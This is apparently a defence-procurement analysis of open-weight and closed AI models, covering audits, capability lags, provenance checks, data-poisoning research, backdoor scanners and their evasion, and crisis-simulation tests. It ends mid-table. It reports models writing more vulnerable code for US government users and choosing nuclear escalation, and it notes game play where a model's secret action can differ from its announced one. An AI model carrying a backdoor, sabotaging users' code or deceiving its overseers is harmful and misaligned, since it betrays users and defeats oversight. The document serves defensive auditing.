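In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies, which differ in access, information and time. Level 1 takes a few weeks, with black-box access to several versions of a model and the ability to switch its filters on and off. Level 2 takes months and adds some internal access, samples of training logs and interviews with staff. At level 3, auditors get the weights, the training data and authority to examine anything that concerns them. Level 4 is continuous verification designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and they warn that audits at levels 1 and 2 are unlikely to detect deliberate deception.

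Open-weight models don't fit this scale well. Anyone who downloads one gets level 3 access to the weights. But if the developer answers no questions, that person knows less about the company than a level 1 auditor, who receives written statements about training and a list of key staff.

### Three offers compared

The table shows what each offer allows by default. A contract can improve the first two columns.

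| What the buyer wants to do | Vendor-hosted model | Closed model installed on a government network | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test on the identical version | Only while the vendor keeps that version available | Yes, until someone installs an update | Yes, for as long as the buyer keeps the file |
| Read internals | No | No, although the weights are in the building | Yes |
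| Re-tune | Only through a service that the vendor offers | Only with the vendor's agreement | Yes |
| See training data | No | No | Usually no, except with fully open models |
| Keep running if the vendor withdraws | No | Possibly, depending on the licence and on any keys that expire | Yes, but without the developer's help |

Installing a closed model on a government network makes it more stable but no easier to examine. Technicians can check the file's digital fingerprint to see whether it has changed, even if they can't open it. An air gap stops the vendor from replacing the model remotely, but the vendor may still have contractual rights over its use, which is why the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court.

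Published audits of a commercial model may not cover the installed copy. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies maintain many variants of a model, including versions tuned for one customer and weights transferred to a customer's own data centre. Auditors can correctly find that the public product is well controlled and miss a riskier version elsewhere. Identical weights can also behave differently when used with different instructions, filters or search tools. A defence buyer therefore needs access to the copy and configuration it will use.

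### Does openness improve security?

Jensen Huang's claim that openness enhances safety and security rests partly on the idea that more people can study an open model, so they should find more of its faults. Recent Chinese models provide some support for this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that AISI ran without using the developer's own service. AISI was also waiting for the weights of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, so that it could test that model the same way. Its US counterpart has examined both models too. Any of these testers can return to the same weights in a year and check the others' results.

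These examiners usually don't have the training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody outside the company can reproduce the model from scratch without that data and the training code. The weights also don't show whether a slant was deliberate. If a model consistently plays down one country's claim to an island, the cause could be slanted web pages, a deliberate choice of data or a later stage of training. Auditors with the weights can measure the slant, but they would probably need the developer's records to explain it. They need separate checks for a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

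The comparison with open-source software is weaker still for repairs. A programmer who finds a flaw in open code can often correct a few lines, and others can read the correction. Fixing a model means re-tuning its weights and testing it again. Copies of the faulty version stay in circulation because the developer can't recall them.

Open weights also help attackers. AISI notes that developers can't monitor or ban users who run a model privately, and that users with the weights can often easily undo its training to refuse. But keeping weights secret doesn't remove the problem. Casper and colleagues report that people found some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model first. The same method might work against an army's privately re-tuned copy of a public model.

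Supporters of open models reply that defenders gain more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. This argument is about whether companies should release such models. A defence buyer is only deciding whether to use weights that are already public, and refusing to use them would not take them away from anyone else.

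For that buyer, openness makes a thorough examination possible, but someone still has to carry it out. *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest post for the technology trade association techUK, argues that a force running a model on its own machines still depends on the vendor's claims about it if the force can't evaluate the model itself. The post reports more than 400 AI initiatives in the UK Ministry of Defence and describes the country's testing capacity as fragmented and short of resources.

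### What open weights cost in capability

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in only 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch required the open model to score higher than the older leader, the lag grew to six months.

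The true gap may be larger. Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but it also notes that outside companies may run open models badly, making them look worse in private tests.

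Estimates for particular skills vary. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warns against applying these results to other abilities. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a wider set of benchmarks, while AISI put the same model five months behind on short cyber tasks.

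More recent figures do not show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In September, it reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A defence buyer would probably be safer planning for a lag of six to eight months than four.

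A force that rules out Chinese models gives up more capability. GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are all Chinese. Kimi K3 has since beaten GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks in CAISI's tests, but it remains well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about 141, roughly the same as o3-mini, a closed model OpenAI released in January 2025.

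Reflection's Beam narrows this difference. It matches GLM-5.2 in the company's own tests. If it also does so on AISI's cyber tasks, then in October 2026 a US open model reached the level of closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, a lag of 8 to 11 months.

A lag in months does not measure how often a model will fail at a given task. A model that is eight months old may write routine letters as well as the newest one, but a difference that doesn't show in letters could be serious in a long planning task.

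### The procurement case for open weights

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, published before 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument from a buyer's point of view. Its most distinctive point is that military models will need re-tuning as conditions change, and if only the original vendor has the weights, no other company can compete for that work. The Pentagon has faced the same problem with hardware. In its nearly $70 billion programme for a new long-range assault aircraft, the US Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for an open design. It chose a company that offered the complete technical data needed for maintenance.

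CSIS compares a model's weights to that technical data. The comparison works for re-tuning, since any qualified contractor can continue training from the weights. It works less well for diagnosis because, unlike a drawing of a gearbox, a list of weights doesn't show what each part does.

CSIS also expects open models to bring in new suppliers and serve specialised uses that large companies neglect. Its argument that the Pentagon can run open models on its own systems is weaker now that closed models are available on classified networks. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and asks for cost figures, so its case supports further study more than a particular purchase.

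Two retired US generals have made the case more forcefully. Marks (2026), in *there’s a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, argues that no commander would accept a weapon or network with a single point of failure, and that the vendor of a closed model can change it or restrict access overnight. He cites reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused to answer harmless questions about biology and chemistry. Dees (2026), in *A retired general’s warning*, objects that vendors' policies let private companies effectively veto military uses of AI. He wants the United States and its allies to have open models they can control and audit, possibly ones the government develops itself.

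Both generals make a stronger case for control than for openness. Dees says that the country builds its own ships, but private shipyards build the navy's new warships, and the government controls them through contracts and rights to technical data. It could try to obtain similar rights from the maker of a closed model. Marks's warning about overnight changes applies fully to a hosted model but much less to one on an air-gapped network.

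Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia makes open models and sells the chips buyers need to run them. Hugging Face benefits when more people share models. Marks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation that would lock in its dominant position, and makers of closed models would gain if new rules held back free competitors. Fortune's notes on the two generals describe their army careers and Marks's work for CNN, but mention no business interests.

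### Closed models under negotiated access

A buyer that wants the most capable model can try to negotiate the access that open weights would have given it. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this without leaking the weights. Auditors can send programs to the vendor's servers, which compute gradients or re-tune a copy and return only the results. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model and have the vendor run them on the real one. Some results would reveal the weights, so the two sides need a procedure for settling objections to particular requests.

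Auditors can also work inside a secure facility under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites on comparable terms. Defence ministries already have security-cleared staff and guarded rooms, and a closed model on a classified network is housed in such a facility. A vendor that fears leaks therefore has less reason to refuse an audit there than it would with an ordinary customer.

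Vendors may still refuse access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Brundage and colleagues found that vendors who do agree can still strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors may publish. Negotiated access also limits how many people can examine the model, and it may end with the contract.

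A large buyer can make access a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into procurement, with especially strong ones for defence. For a closed model, the contract could require the vendor to provide a frozen version for repeat tests, let auditors compute gradients and re-tune a test copy, and disclose whether particular test material was in the training data. Officials have disclosed so little about the May 2026 agreements that outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon asked for any of these terms.

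How hard a buyer should press for access depends on the use. For a tool that drafts routine letters, black-box access to a frozen version is probably enough. A tool that summarises intercepted messages has to withstand text that an enemy has planted, so its auditors need gradients and a copy they can re-tune. If the vendor of the best closed model won't provide these, an open-weight model may be the better choice even though it lags behind the closed one. The staff can measure how much worse it performs by giving both models the same past reports and comparing the errors.

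## Checking the model's origin and looking for tampering

Armed forces usually get open-weight models as files from a public website. Technicians can tell with near certainty whether anyone changed the files after the publisher released them. With more work, they can usually find out who published the model and which earlier models it came from. Detecting a backdoor in the weights is much harder, and no existing test can rule one out.

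### Publisher and ancestry

Many available models are altered versions of other models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. Anyone who re-tuned a derivative, or a model it came from, could have changed the derivative's behaviour.

A product's name may not reveal which model it was built on. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the US company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The War Department has barred its employees and contractors from using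 Chinese models on government systems, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). A contractor could break that rule unknowingly by buying a tool with an American name.

An auditor can start by reading the model's published description and licence, and asking the supplier to name every model the model was built from. Technicians who have the weights can check the supplier's answer by comparing them with other models' weights. Re-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a re-tuned model's weights stay far closer to the original's than an unrelated model's would. This comparison fails for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model need not share any weights with the old one.

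A model's ancestry shows who could have tampered with it, but not whether anyone did. A trustworthy publisher may also have trained on poisoned data without noticing.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one of half a trillion weights. If the file's hash matches the publisher's, the file has not been damaged or replaced since the publisher calculated the hash. Technicians should repeat the comparison after carrying the file across an air gap.

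If the publisher's hash is on the same web page as the file, an intruder who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the intruder would have to steal the secret key as well. But a valid signature shows only who approved the file. If the weights already contained a backdoor when the publisher signed the hash, the signature will still be valid.

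Compressed copies of a model need separate checks. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded a version that stores weights in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version. The 8-bit and 16-bit files have different hashes. If an unknown third party had made the 8-bit version, Z.ai's signature on the original would not cover it.

CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to rule out errors in its own setup. This is good practice that a buyer can follow, but matching scores provide almost no evidence against tampering, because a model with a backdoor can score normally whenever the trigger is absent.

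### File formats, added components and the bill of materials

Tampering can affect the code around a model as well as its weights (The Hacker News, 2026). Some older formats for storing weights can contain code that runs when a computer loads the file. Safer formats hold only numbers and their labels. Accepting only those formats blocks this route for malicious code, but does not show whether the weights themselves are harmless.

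The food delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it checks model files with hashes and permits only secure formats (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). It also treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. A defence ministry should be able to take at least these precautions.

Technicians also need to inspect everything that comes with the weights, including the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens), the template that wraps each prompt, the settings, and any programs the model needs. Some suppliers add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the main file. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists adapters among the routes for backdoors, so approval of a base model should not extend automatically to an adapter.

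The results belong in a bill of materials, a list of everything in the system. For a re-tuned summarising tool, it would give the publisher, version and hash of the base model, each earlier model, the re-tuning data, any adapter, the tokeniser and the software that runs them. It should also record who checked each entry and when. If somebody later finds a backdoor in one of the earlier models, staff can search the lists to identify every affected tool. Without the lists, they would have to ask every unit and contractor, whose staff may not know.

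A bill of materials can list every file in a model and still include little about the training data. For most open-weight models, the data entry will be blank or vague. This is a serious gap because an attacker may need to control only a tiny part of the data.

### How few poisoned documents suffice

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. For a large model, even 0.1% is an impractical amount of text. In 2025, a team from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

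*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 72 models, trained from scratch, that had 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each combination three times. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

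The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack was no less effective on them. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion.

The team found the same pattern in re-tuning, which matters more directly to an army. They trained a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model the team re-tuned through OpenAI's service. An army therefore can't count on a large set of clean staff papers to offset a few bad examples from a contractor.

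The team tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, switching from English to German or dropping a refusal. A backdoor that makes a model sabotage a long task might need many more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model they tested was small by current standards. Reflection's Beam has about 38 times as many weights. The flat trend makes it unlikely that size alone protects a model, but nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to compromise Beam.

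An attacker who can edit a model's weights doesn't need to tamper with the developer's data. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, re-tuned an open-weight model so that it reliably wrote code with a serious flaw. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is*. Her copy would fail a hash check against the original. But a buyer who accepted it as a new product and had no original to compare it with couldn't detect the change this way, which is why a model's ancestry matters.

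### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Testers can't find a trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 32 years. A nearly correct guess may not help, because in several of Souly and colleagues' experiments the models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

Detection programs narrow the search by using traces left by training. Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models in February. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce memorised poisoned examples, then looks for strings that recur in them. It ranks those strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the internal process that sets how much each earlier token counts.

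*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, six models had backdoors that made them write insecure code, which varies from one response to the next. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these six.

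The samples are small. If the models count as independent tests, detecting 36 out of 41 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 74% to 96%. By the formula that gave 299 trials for the summarising tool, raising no alarm on 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers. It can miss a trigger that depends on context, or one in a model that an attacker has trained to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. AI News notes that a buyer needs the weights and tokeniser to run the scanner, so customers of a hosted model must rely on the vendor's checks.

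Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks possible trigger tokens by examining a model's weights without running it. The method ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models with a few hundred million weights each. But a clean model would also have a top-ranked token, so an auditor would need to know how high a score must be to cause concern.

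A tool can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for a trigger's topic. One test model repeated a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have given an analyst a good idea where to look next.

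Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity have also detected when a planted backdoor was about to cause misbehaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that they scored a case of misbehaviour higher than a normal case in more than 99% of comparisons. Such classifiers could help an army monitor a tool in use, but an auditor checking a model before purchase would still need an input that triggers the behaviour.

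### What an alarm means

Suppose an armed force scans 10,000 models, of which 1% contain a backdoor. The scanner detects 90% of the backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. These numbers are invented.

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 models, 100 of which contain a backdoor. It flags 90 of those 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models contain a backdoor, so a flagged model has about a 15% chance of containing one. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 contain a backdoor, so a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of containing one.

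In general, if the share of models with a backdoor is *p*, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The answer depends heavily on the prior *p*, the chance of a backdoor before the scan. It also depends on whether the scanner works as well against this attacker as it did in trials.

| Prior | Detection rate | False alarms | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
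|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 30% | 5% | 6% | 0.7% |

Nobody knows the prior probability that a real model contains a backdoor. There is no reliable count of backdoored models among the hundreds of thousands on public sites, and successful backdoors go unnoticed. The prior should be higher for an anonymous derivative than for a signed release from a company that the buyer can sue, and higher again if a hostile intelligence service had both access and a motive. Checks on origin can't reveal a backdoor, but they should affect how an auditor interprets a scan.

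Detection rates are uncertain because researchers measure them mostly on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted. An intelligence service could download a published scanner and keep adjusting its backdoor until the scanner missed it. Khilar tested a milder version of this with eight models trained to evade the method. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but no longer ranked first overall. Khilar identified the cause of this remaining weakness but didn't fix it.

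A second scanner helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the original example, a second alarm from an equally good scanner would raise the chance of a backdoor from 15% to 77%. Two scanners that both look for memorised phrases would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

An alarm may still justify rejecting a model that is probably clean. Microsoft's method detects backdoors but does not remove them, and AI News says the main option for a flagged model is to discard it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that some specialised training has reduced the effect of backdoors in experiments, even when the trigger was unknown. An army that used such training would still have to show that the repair had worked. If it only needs a model for drafting letters, it can choose another one. Rejection is a greater loss when the flagged model is one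 of the few non-Chinese models good enough for the task.

### What the tests of Chinese models show

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has published the main official evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. The evaluations contain evidence of weaknesses, but weaknesses alone are not evidence of sabotage.

CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes the first large evaluation, in which CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks in 2025. CAISI found shortcomings in the DeepSeek models' security and problems with censorship. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The comparison supports conclusions only about those three DeepSeek models, and a model can be easy to attack simply because its developer put little effort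 into defending it.

Censorship is more clearly deliberate. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Help Net Security notes that Chinese law requires models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", so this is a publicly known requirement rather than a secret trigger. It could still do serious harm in intelligence work, because an army that tested such a model only in English could miss the censorship and approve the model for summarising Chinese documents.

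The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was more favourable on one point. CAISI tested whether text planted in emails, calendar entries or documents could hijack the model into carrying out an attacker's task, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that an automated system developed specifically for it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed US ones. Its refusals were less consistent, as it rejected most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work.

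Weak refusals matter a great deal for public safety but less for an army that intends to remove some refusals anyway. None of the benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment tests for backdoors, and CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro examined only capability and cost. These evaluations therefore can't show whether a model has been tampered with.

The most suggestive evidence comes from more than 2,800 trials that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran in May 2026 on four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6. The trials varied who the user claimed to be. Help Net Security reports that three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the prompt described the user as working for the US government. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more flaws for a government agency than for an unspecified user. Claude, by contrast, wrote more secure code for government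 users. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall flaw score of the five.

Qwen3-Coder drew attention again in October. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one, and that a request on behalf of a US defence contractor made the code 19% more likely to be hackable. The 19% and 130% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the effect shrank.

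Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. One innocent explanation is that a prompt mentioning a government agency may lead a model to write a longer or more elaborate program, which has more places for flaws. Another is that the training data may associate US agencies with older, less secure code. An auditor could test these explanations by requesting the same program for US, French and invented ministries, changing only the name, and counting flaws per thousand lines. If the flaw rate rose only for US users, the first explanation would be less likely, but this would not prove intent.

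A model that writes weaker code for its users is unfit to buy as a coding tool, whether or not the weakness is deliberate. But intent does affect how suspicious an auditor should be of the same publisher's other models. Microsoft's scanner may miss context-dependent triggers such as a "US defence contractor" persona, so an army needs trials like these as well as scans.

The House committees argue that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren says the committees are vague about specific risks and that any AI system could have hidden security problems. He is right that a US model needs the same tests, because anyone may have poisoned the public web pages it learned from. But a publisher subject to a rival government's orders has a motive to tamper that most other publishers lack, which justifies assuming a higher risk before testing. The committees prepared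 a classified annex, so their public findings may not include all of their evidence.

### Section 1513

US law may eventually make some of these checks compulsory for defence contractors. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. According to *CMMC For AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework has to address data poisoning, deliberate tampering and accidental exposure of data. It covers model weights, source code, and the data, methods and software used in development. It will concentrate on highly capable systems that are likely to attract attackers.

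The Pentagon must then put the framework into its purchasing rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its existing scheme for assessing contractors' security. It must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development and deployment. This leaves officials considerable room to decide that a check on training data, for example, would cause too much delay.

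Congress set no deadline for the framework. It asked for a plan with milestones and a progress report by 16 June 2026, but neither binds contractors, who will have no duties under the framework until the Pentagon amends its purchasing rules. The certification scheme began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and became final in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, it would become final around 2031.

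The neighbouring Section 1512, which covers the AI that the Pentagon uses, sets firmer deadlines. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, it requires a department-wide security policy within 180 days, which meant by mid-June 2026. The policy must address risks including data poisoning, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A report on threats and countermeasures was due by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

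Section 1513 also fits open-weight models awkwardly. Its security requirements apply to organisations that contract with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. A company doesn't enter into such a contract by publishing weights on a public website. The duty would therefore fall on the contractor that installs the model, who may know little more about the training data than the Pentagon does. Until the framework is in force, a contracting officer can still require a declaration of the model's ancestry, signed hashes and a bill of materials as a condition of purchase.

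## Testing behaviour and looking for hidden aims

A model from a known publisher, with matching hashes and a clean backdoor scan, may still do a job badly, or do it well while favouring something its users never asked for, such as another country's interests. Testers need to look for both faults before an army pays to re-tune the model. The cheapest tests should come first, since a model that can't do the work can be rejected without studying its internals.

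### The order of testing

Testing starts with the job the model will do. For a tool that summarises intelligence reports, working analysts collect past reports, list the facts a good summary must include, and decide in advance which omissions count as serious. Another analyst should then summarise the same reports without seeing the list. If two competent analysts disagree about what matters, the test can't separate a bad summary from a defensible one, and the analysts need to rewrite it.

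Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, argue that institutions should test off-the-shelf models against their own standards, which differ even within one government, before using them. They point to NIPRGPT, a US Air Force platform that let personnel try out models without any measures for particular tasks. Their own precautions are worth copying. At least two people other than its writer checked each question for wording that favoured one answer, and the researchers kept most of the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them.

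Marking hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so testers often use another language model to do it. That model may share the blind spots of the one being tested. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes improving such marking with traditional wargaming practices, in which umpires judge moves that have no textbook answer. At the least, specialists should mark a random sample themselves and count how often they disagree with the model's marks.

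The process should stop if the model's failure rate in task testing exceeds the limit that officials set beforehand. An army might still keep a model that failed only because it didn't know military abbreviations, since re-tuning could fix that. A model that invents casualties is a worse candidate for re-tuning. Any re-tuned version would have to restart the process from the beginning.

A model that passes goes on to stress tests, in which testers damage the inputs. They remove a page, put the wrong date on a report, add a report that contradicts the others, or ask a question that the material can't answer. A good model points out the gap or conflict. Testers run the clean and damaged versions of each job and compare the outputs to see how much the damage changed them. They should also make changes that ought not to matter, such as rewording the request. The process should stop if the model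 fills gaps with invented facts more often than the limit allows, or if harmless changes regularly reverse its advice.

Adversarial testers try to make the tool fail, using the access and time that the security claim specifies. One success can be enough to stop the process, for instance if planted text reliably makes the tool omit an enemy unit and no filter or human check reliably blocks the attack.

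Testers examine the model's internals last, because this takes skilled people and the results are hard to interpret without a record of how the model behaves. If they find evidence of a hidden aim and confirm it in the model's behaviour, the process should stop. An unexplained internal signal is weak evidence by itself, but it should delay approval while testers investigate.

### What crisis simulations have measured

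The most developed public tests of military judgement concern advice in international crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation using models that are now obsolete. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each copy wrote down its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack), running each combination ten times.

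Each action scored 2^*x* − 4, where *x* runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear attack. De-escalation scored −2, a violent but non-nuclear action 28 and a nuclear one 60. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. No model de-escalated by a statistically significant amount in any situation, and all five tended to build up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear escalation in about 7% of its actions.

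The average score could mislead a buyer because it adds up a model's actions, so a model can appear more escalatory just by acting more often. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama 2 Chat 4.44, largely because GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions. Yet GPT-4 chose no violent or nuclear actions, while about 2.6% of Llama's actions were violent and 0.2% nuclear. An auditor should therefore count the worst actions separately and set a separate limit for them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on the same design, with different countries, situations and actions, and extends it from escalation to legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

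Jensen and his colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, considered simulations too cumbersome to repeat for every new model, so they used single questions with two or three possible answers. They wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then swapped country names to produce 66,473 questions. Of the seven models they tested, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most readily, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. The small Llama model chose force far more often than the 70-billion-weight model from the same family, so a buyer can't assume that the results for one size apply to another.

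The advice also depended on which country was asking. When the only choices were force or no force, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026) extended the work to eight models, including one from DeepSeek. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. US planners might therefore get advice that is too aggressive, and if they used the same model to predict what Russia would do, the forecast might be too mild.

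Part of the measured escalation also came from the choice of answers offered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was restraint, but mostly chose a threat of force when the researchers offered that as a third option. CSIS wants governments to use the benchmark to evaluate models before deployment. The benchmark can show that two models differ, but not which is better, because its questions have no agreed right answers and force is sometimes the right response. Scale AI, which has worked on military decision systems for the US government, has a commercial interest in the finding that buyers need special tests and re-tuning.

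### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more capable models in longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

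| Model | Nuclear threats or displays, or worse | Tactical nuclear use, or worse | Threats of strategic nuclear attack, or worse | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
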